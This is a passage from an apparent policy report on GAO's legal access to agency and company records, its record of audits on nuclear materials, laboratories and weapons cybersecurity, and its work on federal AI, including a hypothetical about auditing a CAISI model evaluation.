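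Agencies seem to be cooperating despite the attacks. Jessica Lucas-Judy, a GAO director, told FedScoop in May 2026 that agencies "continue to be responsive" to GAO's recommendations. But a Comptroller General who wanted to spare the White House could do so quietly, by declining requests, assigning few staff or narrowing the questions. Congress can make this harder by passing a law that requires AI audits and specifies the questions and a deadline. GAO can decline a senator's request, but it would have to do an audit required by law, and a missing or evasive report would be easy to notice.

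## What records GAO can obtain, and what it cannot

Even an audit that Congress orders depends on records the agency holds. GAO has had a legal right to agencies' records since 1921 and has been able to sue for them since 1980. It appears to have sued the executive branch for records only once, and it lost.

### From a request to a lawsuit

Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give GAO the information GAO requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organization and finances. GAO may inspect the agency's records to get this information. A record's confidentiality alone does not entitle an agency to withhold it, because GAO must protect the record as strictly as the agency does, and GAO staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it.

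Most audits never get past polite requests. But suppose GAO's auditors ask for the memo on the water utilities in December and have received nothing by February 1. The Comptroller General can then take these steps:

1. Send the head of the agency, here the Commerce Secretary, a written request that states GAO's legal authority and its reason for wanting the record. This is usually called a demand letter.
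2. Wait 20 days for a reply, which must describe any record the department is withholding and explain why.
3. If GAO still has not seen the record, file a report with the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the secretary and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, sue the secretary in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can order the department to produce the record and punish a refusal as contempt of court.

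GAO could therefore sue in mid-March, a year after the testing team wrote the memo.

The law bars GAO from suing for a record in three situations. The first is when the record relates to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when a statute specifically exempts the record. The third is when the president or the budget director certifies, within the second 20 days, that the Freedom of Information Act would let the agency withhold the record as an internal deliberation or a law enforcement file, and that disclosure could be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government." Whoever certifies this must sign the certification personally and explain it fully to GAO and Congress.

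The memo would be a good candidate for certification, because staff advice to a director is a typical internal deliberation. It would be harder to argue that the government could not function properly if auditors read it, but the section gives GAO no way to appeal a certification. Russ Vought, the budget director and one of the two people who can sign one, has said that GAO should not exist, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

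### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush put Vice President Dick Cheney in charge of a task force on energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had heard that the task force was meeting with outsiders, including political donors, and asked GAO to find out who had attended.

GAO requested names, dates, subjects and costs, and asked how the task force had chosen its guests. Cheney's lawyers replied that GAO had no authority to investigate the task force, and that the Constitution would bar the investigation even if it did. They provided some expense records, which GAO said did not explain what the money was for, and later the names of six staff members. GAO dropped its request for minutes and notes, but the two sides still did not reach a deal. The Comptroller General, David Walker, sent a demand letter in July 2001, reported to Congress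 in August, paused after the attacks of September 11, and sued in February 2002. A certification from the president or the budget director might have prevented the suit, but neither had issued one.

Judge John Bates dismissed the case for lack of standing on December 9, 2002, without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* explains that Bates saw Walker as an agent of Congress with no personal stake. Bates also found Congress's general interest in oversight too vague to count as an injury, partly because no committee had requested or subpoenaed the documents.

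Four Democratic senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had urged GAO to continue. But Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed in a footnote to *Walker v. Cheney* that they had not signed as chairs or used committee letterhead.

*Flaws in the District Court Decision*, a critique published on a House committee's website, objected that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency also has only an official interest in enforcing environmental law, yet nobody thinks this prevents the agency from suing polluters. This is a reasonable point about official interests, but it doesn't fully answer Bates. He was mainly worried about judges settling a fight between Congress and the White House, a problem that the agency's suits against companies don't raise.

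GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. It said the ruling was wrong but that an appeal would take several years and a lot of money. It also argued that the decision applied only to the unusual facts of the case and did not affect its rights against ordinary agencies. GAO may be right about this, since Cheney was not a department head, but Bates did not clearly limit his reasoning to presidents and vice presidents.

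The ruling mattered most for negotiations that never reach a court. In 2000, before the ruling, GAO sought records on how the government approved United Nations peacekeeping missions. The State Department refused at first, then agreed to reasonable access after a demand letter. The Defense Department agreed only after GAO filed its report to Congress, the last step before a suit. The National Security Council kept refusing, and the budget director protected it with a certification. The threat of a suit therefore got GAO records from two of the three bodies and forced a senior official to take responsibility for the third refusal. After *Walker*, an agency's lawyers could reasonably doubt that GAO would sue, or that it would win.

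Congress tried to restore the threat of a lawsuit with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the records GAO needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions." The Act also requires courts to treat this authorization as continuing until Congress repeals it. This addresses one of Bates's objections, that a general power granted in 1980 did not show that the Congress of 2002 wanted the lawsuit. It may not resolve the others, because standing is a constitutional requirement and Congress cannot create an injury just by declaring that somebody may sue. GAO does not appear to have tested the new wording in court.

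The same law dealt with a narrower problem, GAO's access to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database that records when people start jobs. The Congressional Record shows House committees settling which of them had jurisdiction over this part of the bill. Naming specific records in a law is less ambitious than trying to overcome a constitutional ruling, but it gives an agency much less room to dispute GAO's access.

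### Intelligence, unvouchered money and interest rates

Intelligence agencies have resisted GAO longer than anyone else has. In 1988 GAO wanted to study whether reports of drug trafficking by Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, had influenced American foreign policy. The Justice Department advised the White House that GAO had no authority to conduct the study. It read the National Security Act as assigning oversight of intelligence to the intelligence committees and excluding GAO. GAO has never accepted this reading.

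In 2010 Congress considered settling the dispute in GAO's favor, but the White House threatened a veto. The intelligence act that became law that year instead required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access, after consulting the Comptroller General. The director issued those rules in 2011 as Intelligence Community Directive 114. The directive requires intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO, but it generally rules out giving GAO information for audits of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities." These include collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and intelligence funding.

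GAO can usually study how the NSA hires people or manages its buildings. It is less clear whether GAO could review the NSA's tests of AI models, which may not count as intelligence work. The NSA would first decide whether they do, and GAO could not easily challenge that decision. An intelligence committee that wanted GAO's help would probably have to negotiate for it.

The directive does not cover CAISI, which is outside the intelligence community. However, GAO cannot sue for records related to activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, whichever agency holds them. A president could plausibly designate CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models this way, and GAO could not then sue for CAISI's files on them.

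Unvouchered spending is money that an official may account for by signing a certificate, without the usual receipts. The CIA is the best-known user. GAO's ordinary right to information does not apply to this money. A separate section of the law lets GAO check some of it, but only to decide whether the spending was lawful and took place. If the government used unvouchered money to pay for a test of an AI model, GAO might confirm the payment but not learn whether the test was any good.

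Congress can also put a subject off limits to GAO by statute. A 1978 law lets GAO audit the Federal Reserve but excludes its deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, along with its dealings with foreign central banks. Congress did not want politicians to use auditors to pressure the people who set interest rates. It made a partial exception in 2010, when it ordered a one-time audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending during the financial crisis.

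The Federal Reserve's exclusion would be a weak precedent for exempting CAISI's scientific judgments from GAO audits, though somebody may eventually propose this on the ground that auditors should not second-guess experts about whether a model is dangerous. Thousands of economists can use public data to criticize the interest rates the Federal Reserve announces, but few people outside CAISI and the developer can see the evidence behind a judgment about a model. GAO might therefore be the only independent reviewer of that judgment.

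### Records in private hands

For AI, the most important limit is that GAO audits the government and has no general right to a company's records. It can subpoena a company only for records that a law or the company's own agreement already entitles it to see.

Federal contracts are the most common source of such a right. Many let GAO examine the contractor's records that relate directly to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted this narrowly. GAO wanted a drug company's records to study the prices the company charged the government. The Court let GAO see records of the direct costs of making the drugs, but not of the company's general spending on research, marketing and administration. An AI developer that sells a chatbot to a federal department could argue for the same limit. GAO could see its invoices, but probably not its research on whether the model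 can attack water utilities, unless the contract had required that research. Grants usually come with similar rights, which would mostly help GAO get records from universities and nonprofits that study AI with federal money.

GAO can also see company records that an agency already has, including trade secrets. So if a developer gives CAISI a confidential report on how it trained a model, GAO can normally read the report in CAISI's files.

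Congress can give GAO broader access through a special statute. A pandemic law reproduced in the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* gave GAO access to the records of private entities that received federal pandemic aid. GAO could also copy the records, interview contractors' staff and inspect facilities. Congress could grant similar access to AI developers' records, but it would have to decide which records to include, since a developer's safety tests are often part of its most valuable research.

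Where GAO has no legal right to a company's records, it can ask the company to volunteer them. Large companies with federal business may want to stay on good terms with Congress, but they don't have to reply. During a review of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, GAO sent two letters to Tesla offices to ask Elon Musk about his role. Someone signed for both, but GAO received no reply, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026).

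Finally, GAO staff can use a company's product like any other customer, openly or in a covert test. But they would see only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on.

The *Walker* ruling probably did not weaken GAO's position against companies. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the judge's objections concerned conflicts between branches of government, which a dispute with a company does not involve. If Congress gave GAO a clear right to developers' records, that right might be easier to enforce than GAO's existing rights against the Commerce Department.

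### Could GAO check a CAISI test?

Suppose that CAISI gives a model 100 chances to take over a simulated water plant. The model succeeds four times, and CAISI reports a success rate of 4 percent in a memo. The developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps the logs, which record every step the model took. CAISI keeps its test plan, a table of results and the memo.

GAO could use these papers and interviews to find out whether CAISI had written its scoring rules before the test, whether anyone had checked the scores, and whether the director had read the memo. If CAISI had skipped a step in its own procedure, GAO could show that.

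It could not tell whether the 4 percent was right. Perhaps 60 of the failed attempts ended because the simulation crashed. The model would then have succeeded in four of 40 valid attempts, or 10 percent. Or the developer may have left a safeguard on by mistake, so the model refused tasks it could have done. An expert could spot either problem in the logs, but the table of results might look normal.

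| Route | Would it get GAO the logs? |
|---|---|
| CAISI's own records | No, unless CAISI kept copies |
| A contract | Probably not, unless it covered the test |
| A grant | Only if the grant paid for the test |
| A special statute | Yes, if Congress passed one that covered them |
| Voluntary cooperation | Only if the developer agreed |
| The public product | No, but GAO could run some tests of its own |

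GAO would therefore report that it could not determine whether the evaluation was sound. That finding would still be useful, because CAISI might not be able to defend a result that GAO could not check, and GAO could recommend that CAISI keep the evidence for its conclusions.

The simplest remedy is for CAISI to keep a copy of the logs. Developers would have some reason to object, since the logs of a successful cyberattack partly show how to repeat it, and a government database of them would be an attractive target. CAISI could instead use its testing agreements to require developers to preserve the logs for several years and let GAO inspect them on the developers' premises. GAO may subpoena records that a company has agreed to let it see, so this clause would give it an enforceable right to the logs without a new law. But testing is voluntary, so a developer could refuse to sign.

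GAO could also ask CAISI to repeat part of the test while an auditor watched. This would catch some mistakes even if the original logs were gone, as long as the developer still had the same version of the model and was willing to share it.

### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

All of this assumes that CAISI and the Commerce Department would hand over their own papers. In May 2026 GAO's leaders told employees that they had met "significant access issues" over the previous year and a half, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. They named Commerce as one of five particularly uncooperative agencies, along with the White House budget office, the housing and education departments, and the Small Business Administration.

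Tully-McManus (2025), in *GAO*, reported that by April 2025 GAO was conducting 39 investigations into frozen funds and that the budget office was not responding to its questions. That June, a small agency that supports museums and libraries also failed to cooperate with GAO, according to POGO's *OMB’s Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*.

The most detailed public account of a refusal concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer finance law. GAO wanted to know the effects of the bureau's large staff cuts. The bureau declined to meet the auditors, promised written answers, asked for several extensions and then did not send the answers. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) explains that GAO had to rely largely on court filings, press releases and other public documents.

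GAO also had trouble getting information for its review of DOGE. It asked 25 agencies about DOGE staff who also held White House positions. Nine provided details, six said they had no such staff, and ten, including Commerce, had not supplied the information by late July 2026. The White House answered some questions but provided no documents and ignored requests for interviews.

In September GAO reported on DOGE's access to computer systems at six agencies. It could not establish how far this access went or whether the agencies had followed security rules, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two of the six agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), from the blog Bureaucracy Times, lists the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department,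 among the six.

These are some of GAO's worst cases, and many were politically sensitive. A spokeswoman said in August 2026 that the "vast majority" of agencies still cooperated. GAO had shown, for example, that the Treasury gave a DOGE employee access to its payment systems without following its own security rules. Earlier administrations also resisted GAO. President Biden's education department regularly delayed giving GAO information about its student aid form until members of Congress intervened. Judicial Watch's *Federal Agencies Block Congressional Probes* described delays and denials by four departments under President Obama.

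GAO does not track how many of its audits run into access problems, so it is hard to say how much worse access has become. GAO should count these audits each year by agency, which would cost little and would show Congress which agencies to press.

### The reasons agencies give

Agencies often cite lawsuits as a reason to withhold records from GAO. The consumer bureau said that litigation limited what it could disclose, and GAO replied that a lawsuit does not limit its right to information. The health department supplied many documents about DOGE but refused to provide screenshots or a walk-through of its systems, partly because what it gave GAO might differ from what it gave a court, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*. Lawyers naturally worry about inconsistent statements, but Congress has a strong interest in learning about them. If litigation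 were a sufficient excuse, Commerce could withhold its AI records for years whenever a developer sued over an export order.

Some agencies have objected that the request came from Democratic ranking members. Section 717 does not mention ranking members, but GAO can adopt their questions as work it starts on its own. The objection is stronger in court. GAO lost its case against Cheney partly because the request came from Dingell and Waxman, who were also ranking members, and not from a committee. So a ranking member who prompts an audit of CAISI may be unable to help GAO finish it if the department refuses to cooperate.

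Agencies also complain about the burden of GAO's requests. The budget office called them "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive," and the consumer bureau objected to "arbitrary deadlines." The bureau had some grounds, since GAO once gave it one day to comment on draft slides. But GAO granted extensions and accepted comments for another three months, and the bureau did not identify a specific error.

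### Stronger enforcement

GAO has mostly responded to delays with patience. Its leaders have told auditors to consider narrowing their requests, to track missed deadlines, and to ask supervisors or members of Congress for help. This is sensible when an agency is overworked, but an agency that wants to hide something can use the extra time to do so.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit of the consumer bureau, wants Congress to issue subpoenas. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2021), which did not become law, would have required agencies to answer GAO's questions for its decisions on budget law. A separate part dealt with enforcing congressional subpoenas. The act would have done little for an audit of AI testing, because such an audit is not usually about budget law.

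A more targeted approach would repair the weaknesses Bates identified. A law ordering an audit of CAISI could list the records GAO must receive, including test logs, and expressly authorize GAO to sue for them. If the department still refused, the committee could subpoena the same records before GAO sued, so that a judge could not call the injury to Congress hypothetical. This might not satisfy every judge, and it would need a majority willing to confront the administration. It would also be slow, since almost 17 months passed between GAO's demand letter to Cheney and the ruling.

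The Comptroller General decides whether to sue. If the Senate confirms Eric Ueland to the post, he may have to decide whether to sue his former colleagues at the White House budget office.

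## What GAO audits changed in nuclear materials, laboratories and weapons

GAO can sometimes investigate without an agency's cooperation. Its investigators invented companies and tried to buy radioactive material to find out whether terrorists could. The NRC, the regulator responsible, acted on one weakness within days of hearing the results, but it has left another unresolved for almost 20 years. GAO's audits of dangerous laboratories and weapons cybersecurity have had similarly mixed results.

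### Three attempts to buy radioactive material

Hospitals and companies use radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilize instruments and find flaws in welds. Terrorists could use it in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The radiation would probably kill few people, but the contaminated area could stay closed for a long time.

Buyers of radioactive material need a license from the NRC or from one of the 40 states that have taken over licensing. An international scale ranks amounts of material by danger. A category 3 amount is enough to cause permanent injury. Category 2 starts at ten times the category 3 minimum, and category 1 starts at 1,000 times that minimum.

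In August 2003 GAO warned that the NRC could license buyers of radioactive material without checking how they would use it. The NRC agreed, referred the problem to a working group and issued new guidance in December 2006. A Senate subcommittee doubted that the guidance was enough and asked GAO to test it.

*Nuclear Security*, by three GAO officials (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney 2007), describes how GAO applied for radioactive materials licenses for two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC sent one company a license after about four weeks, without a visit. GAO withdrew the other application after a state examiner said she would inspect the company's office, which did not exist. The investigators then altered the NRC license, and two suppliers agreed to sell them devices that together held a category 3 amount of radioactive material.

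In 2015 GAO tried again with three invented companies. This time it rented premises for them but left the space empty, so that a careful inspector would refuse the license. Two regulators refused. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that in the third case the official believed GAO's promises about what the company would build and handed over a license at the end of the visit. GAO altered that license too, and suppliers agreed to sell it amounts of material that together reached category 2.

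In its third test, described in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO forged a license instead of applying for one. Two vendors shipped a category 3 amount of radioactive material to GAO's shell companies, and the investigators refused both packages on delivery.

| Report | What GAO tried | What succeeded | NRC's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two license applications | One license, and two offers to sell | Suspended licensing and issued stricter guidance |
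| 2016 | Three license applications | One license, and two offers to sell | Retrained inspectors |
| 2022 | Purchases from two vendors with a forged license | Both | Promised a new rule by late 2023 |

The first test is the best evidence that a GAO audit can change how an agency behaves. GAO's written advice in 2003 took more than three years to produce guidance, and that guidance made site visits optional. GAO told the NRC about the covert test on June 1, 2007, and the NRC issued stricter interim guidance on June 12. The NRC (2007) acknowledged that GAO had "pointed out an area where our process could be improved" and announced that all new applicants for these materials would have to meet with its staff. It also played down the danger, comparing the radiation from GAO's hypothetical bomb to that of a CAT scan.

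The visits seem to have worked, since they were an important reason for both refusals in 2015. The state that stopped GAO in 2007 already visited every new applicant, so GAO did not invent this remedy, but it had shown the NRC what could happen without a visit.

The 2015 test was too small to show how often regulators make mistakes, but it raised doubts about how the NRC judges regulators. The regulator that licensed the fake company had been rated satisfactory in every area of its latest NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened supervision because of problems with its licensing staff.

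### Two tied votes

A visit does not help if the buyer never applies for a license. For category 1 and 2 amounts, the seller must check the buyer's license with a regulator, and a national system tracks the material. The NRC requires neither for category 3.

GAO recommended tracking category 3 material in 2008. The NRC's staff supported this in 2009, but the commissioners split two to two, so nothing changed. In 2016 GAO recommended that sellers also check category 3 licenses with a regulator. The staff advised against it in 2017, but the commissioners ordered a draft rule in December 2021. The staff delivered one a year later. In March 2024 the commissioners, with one of their five seats empty, again split two to two.

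According to GAO, the NRC had done nothing more about the rule by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on licenses that are harder to forge, and expected to finish testing them in early 2027. GAO had first asked the NRC in July 2007 to look for ways to prevent counterfeiting. GAO recorded all three of its 2007 recommendations as implemented, but later found that the NRC had not carried out one of them effectively.

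The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about which harms to count. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation, while GAO also wants it to count evacuation, cleanup and lost business. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) cites estimates by Sandia, the weapons laboratory, that one dirty bomb could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. An accident in 2019 supports GAO's view. A contractor at a Seattle medical center broke open a radioactive source, releasing less than a category 3 amount. The building stayed closed for almost two years, and the accident cost $156 million.

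The NRC replies that an attack is unlikely and that its rules are adequate. White (2016) noted on the agency's blog that a task force of 14 federal agencies had found no significant gaps in the security of radioactive sources. But the NRC leads that task force. In 2010, the task force's members agreed to count economic damage when deciding whether a dirty bomb would be "significant," a definition the NRC accepted but does not use in its own rules.

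Tracking category 3 material and adding the licenses to a national database would cost about $27 million over ten years. This would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one attack in that time by about one in 1,000. A system that only inconvenienced honest buyers would not achieve even that small reduction. In 2017, the NRC's staff estimated the costs of tracking but did not quantify its benefits, so their analysis could not show whether it would be worthwhile.

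The NRC's refusal is unusual among the agencies that GAO audits on this subject. By September 2024 it had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012. Three other agencies and offices that guard against dirty bombs had fully carried out 21 of their 22. One of them reconsidered a plan to replace its radiation detectors and canceled it because the existing ones were good enough.

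But the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) now proposes to loosen the rules for the more dangerous amounts of radioactive material. It would end weekly checks that category 2 material is still there, the separate requirement to maintain and test alarms, and the repeat background checks done every ten years on people with unescorted access. The NRC argues that companies must keep their alarms working anyway, and that the repeat checks have never led a company to revoke anyone's access.

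That is a reason to doubt the value of the checks, but people with legitimate access can be dangerous. In 2019 Arizona police arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, planned to release the material at a shopping mall. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that the NRC plans to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027. In September 2026 a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gave the NRC 15 days to justify this and its other rule changes.

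### Laboratories that nobody counts

High-containment laboratories study pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Their number grew quickly after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, as several agencies paid for new laboratories without a common plan.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported that none of the 12 federal agencies its auditors asked was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories. The health and agriculture departments jointly ran the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold pathogens on an official list, but some pathogens that need high containment were not on it. As a result, nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories there were, whether the country needed more, or how much total risk they posed.

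The auditors also studied four incidents, including Texas A&M University's failure to report infections among its staff and a British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began at a laboratory site. These cases showed that accidents happen and that regulators relied heavily on laboratories to report their own mistakes, but not how common accidents were.

GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser name one body to evaluate all the laboratories and develop national standards for building and running them. The White House did not comment in 2009 and rejected the idea in 2012, so GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. Some scientists also disliked it; the virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist, "We are oversighted enough." National standards might have burdened researchers who already had several regulators, but counting the laboratories would have required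 little of them.

The departments did make smaller changes. In March 2010, six months after the report, they clarified what counts as an exposure to a dangerous pathogen. GAO had also asked them for a way to share lessons from accidents. It accepted a new hotline for anonymous complaints as meeting this request, though a hotline can reveal accidents without anyone sharing the lessons from them.

GAO's record of a third recommendation, that both departments develop better technology for keeping track of their pathogens, is harder to defend. GAO lists the health department as having done so, but the evidence it gives is the new definition of exposure and the hotline, neither of which tracks pathogens. It lists the Agriculture Department as not having done so, although that department had at least issued new guidance on inventories.

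*GAO Sounds Alarm on Need for Standards at MCM Labs* (Serebrov 2013) reported that GAO repeated its main finding in March 2013. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. The accident led the CDC to stop shipping dangerous material from its high-containment laboratories on July 11, although GAO had been warning about laboratory safety since 2007. Five days later GAO told Congress that oversight was still fragmented and that laboratories largely policed themselves, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

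GAO had more success with narrower questions. In January 2023 it examined the health department's policy on research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Agencies had to refer a project for extra review if they "reasonably anticipated" such a result. GAO complained that this phrase allowed inconsistent interpretations, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A new government policy defined the phrase in May 2024. GAO probably deserves some of the credit, but the debate over the origins of Covid had already put pressure on the government to tighten the rules.

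The new policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. The deadline passed without a replacement. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) asked the health department to publish more about how it reviews risky projects. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, the department neither agreed nor disagreed but said it would try to be more open.

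There is still no single body in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that some of the rules cover only federally funded research. A privately funded laboratory can therefore escape them. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed private laboratory with containers labeled as holding dangerous pathogens. The case shows how little the federal government may know about private laboratories, although this one was not a high-containment laboratory.

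### Weapons that testers could take over

GAO's October 2018 report on weapons cybersecurity relied on tests by the Pentagon's own experts. Between 2012 and 2017, these testers found mission-threatening weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined, usually with only simple tools. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

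The program offices that manage each weapon's development often discounted these results. Some officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received information or access that an outsider would not have. That objection could be fair for a particular test, but the NSA told GAO that testers got this help to make up for their limited time and money, which would not constrain a foreign government in the same way. Some officials were confident that their weapons were secure even though nobody had tested them.

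Even when officials accepted a result, they did not always fix the problem. One test report showed that a program had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test. Secrecy made it hard for programs to warn each other about classified weaknesses. It also kept the weapons' names out of GAO's public report, so readers could not check whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

GAO warned in 1996 that intruders were getting into Pentagon computers, including some that supported weapons research. It later concluded that the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons until around 2014, about 18 years after that warning, although the warning was about computers in general. The Pentagon had already strengthened its testing rules, and Congress had ordered a review of major weapons in 2015, so GAO's 2018 report cannot have caused the first improvements. GAO's main contribution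 was to collect scattered test results and show that the problem affected almost every program.

Later reviews found partial progress. In 2020 GAO reported that some major programs were late in completing cybersecurity assessments. In March 2021 it found that the Pentagon was testing more and had given programs better access to experts, but that three of the five contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. Under such a contract, a contractor could deliver an insecure weapon and still meet the terms, leaving the government to pay for the repairs. The Air Force had already told its programs how to write these requirements, and GAO recommended that the other services do the same.

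Future audits may have less test evidence to draw on because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office by about half in May 2025. That office oversees much of the testing that revealed these weaknesses, and GAO cannot easily replace it.

### When an audit brings change

| Problem | GAO's first warning | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for invented companies | August 2003 | Visits or meetings from mid-2007 | Almost 4 years |
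| Purchases with false licenses | July 2007 | None yet | Over 19 years |
| No tracking of category 3 material | June 2008 | None | Over 18 years |
| Unclear definition of laboratory exposure | September 2009 | New definition in March 2010 | 6 months |
| No body responsible for all high-containment laboratories | September 2009 | None | Over 17 years |
| Weak cybersecurity in weapons | 1996, in general terms | Stronger testing from about 2014 | About 18 years |

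GAO was most effective when it could show that an agency had failed by its own standards. The NRC already wanted to license only genuine businesses, so it could not defend licensing an invented one. It was harder for GAO to fault the NRC over the sellers in the later tests, because the NRC's rules did not specifically require sellers to check category 3 licenses with a regulator. To change those rules, GAO had to persuade the commissioners that economic damage mattered, which a third successful covert test did not show.

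A demonstration also works less well when officials can dispute the test. GAO's fake companies had to meet the same requirements as any other applicant, but the Pentagon's testers had special access, which gave program offices an excuse to ignore them. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a fair test would make unwelcome results harder to dismiss.

Whether an audit leads to change also depends on who can make the change. The NRC's staff could rewrite guidance in 11 days, but a new rule needed a majority of commissioners. The laboratories had no equivalent of the NRC. GAO could ask the White House to put somebody in charge, but when the White House refused, no agency had clearly failed to do its job. Congress can settle such a question by law, and in 2024 GAO asked it to consider requiring the NRC to track category 3 material and strengthen its license checks.

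If a written rule required CAISI to warn endangered companies within two weeks, auditors could show that it broke the rule when it failed to warn the water utilities in that time. Without such a rule, the director could argue that warning them was the job of the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security. GAO would then face the same difficulty as with the laboratories, and Congress would have to decide whose job it was.

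## What GAO has found about AI

GAO's audits of nuclear materials worked best when auditors could hold an agency to a standard it already accepted. AI had few such standards, so GAO wrote its own. In June 2021, it published a framework for judging whether federal agencies use AI responsibly. Experts from government, industry and nonprofits helped with it (Martin, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*, 2021).

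The framework's four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each lists good practices, along with questions and procedures for auditors. GAO later used the framework to audit a Department of Homeland Security AI tool that looked for personal information in reports about cyber threats. The table shows the kinds of questions an auditor would ask about that tool. The last column is hypothetical, since GAO designed the framework for AI that agencies use themselves, but the same questions would work for a CAISI test.

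| Part | Question about the Homeland Security tool | Question about a CAISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is responsible if the tool misses something? | Who has to act on a serious finding? |
| Data | Where did the data behind the tool come from, and is it reliable? | Do the test tasks resemble real attacks? |
| Performance | How often does the tool fail, and how often is too often? | What score counts as dangerous, and who decided? |
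| Monitoring | Does anyone check that the tool still works? | Does CAISI test again after the developer updates the model? |

The Department of Homeland Security had fully carried out four of the 11 practices GAO checked and partly carried out five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. The two it had not carried out were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data was reliable.

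Those questions have become harder to answer since 2021. An agency can at least find out what data went into a small tool it builds, but it usually cannot do so for a frontier model it buys, because the developer treats its training data as a trade secret.

### Ninety-four requirements

In September 2025 GAO published an inventory of the government's AI rules for its own agencies. GAO started this review itself, which it rarely does. Its auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and found 94 requirements that were still current and affected the whole government. For example, agencies must list their uses of AI every year and appoint a chief AI officer.

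GAO also identified ten bodies that advise on or coordinate federal AI work, most of them in or attached to the White House. CAISI was not among them, although testing commercial models was already its job. This may be because GAO looked for bodies set up by a law, an executive order, the White House or a committee, while CAISI got its role from the Commerce Secretary.

An inventory can show Congress where duties overlap and where there are none. This one shows how little the rules covered the testing of companies' models, since most of the 94 requirements concern how agencies use, buy or study AI. But it does not show whether agencies obey the rules, and it aged quickly. Two months into the review, President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which contained more than 100 requirements. The list ends in July 2025, so it omits Executive Order 14409, issued almost a year later.

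GAO had examined compliance in December 2023, in the audit that made 35 recommendations. Agencies at the time reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but some of their lists were incomplete or inaccurate. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. One of the four, which addressed one of the field's less urgent problems, asked the government's personnel office to list programs that rotate staff between jobs and work out how those programs could spread AI skills.

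Most of GAO's other recent AI audits are also about the government's own use of AI. In July 2025 GAO reported that 11 agencies' known uses of AI had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. In another report, GAO found that four agencies, including the Pentagon, did not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. In March 2026 GAO called on the White House budget office to fix privacy gaps in its guidance to agencies. These subjects are worth auditing, especially when agencies use AI to make decisions about people, but Congress can learn very little from these audits about whether the models themselves are dangerous.

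### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The Pentagon wrote the principles of GAO's framework into its 2023 AI strategy, and GAO accepted that this met the intent of an earlier recommendation. The same year, the department authorized ten positions for the office in charge of "Responsible AI," its name for making military AI safe and trustworthy. But the office had filled only three of them by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

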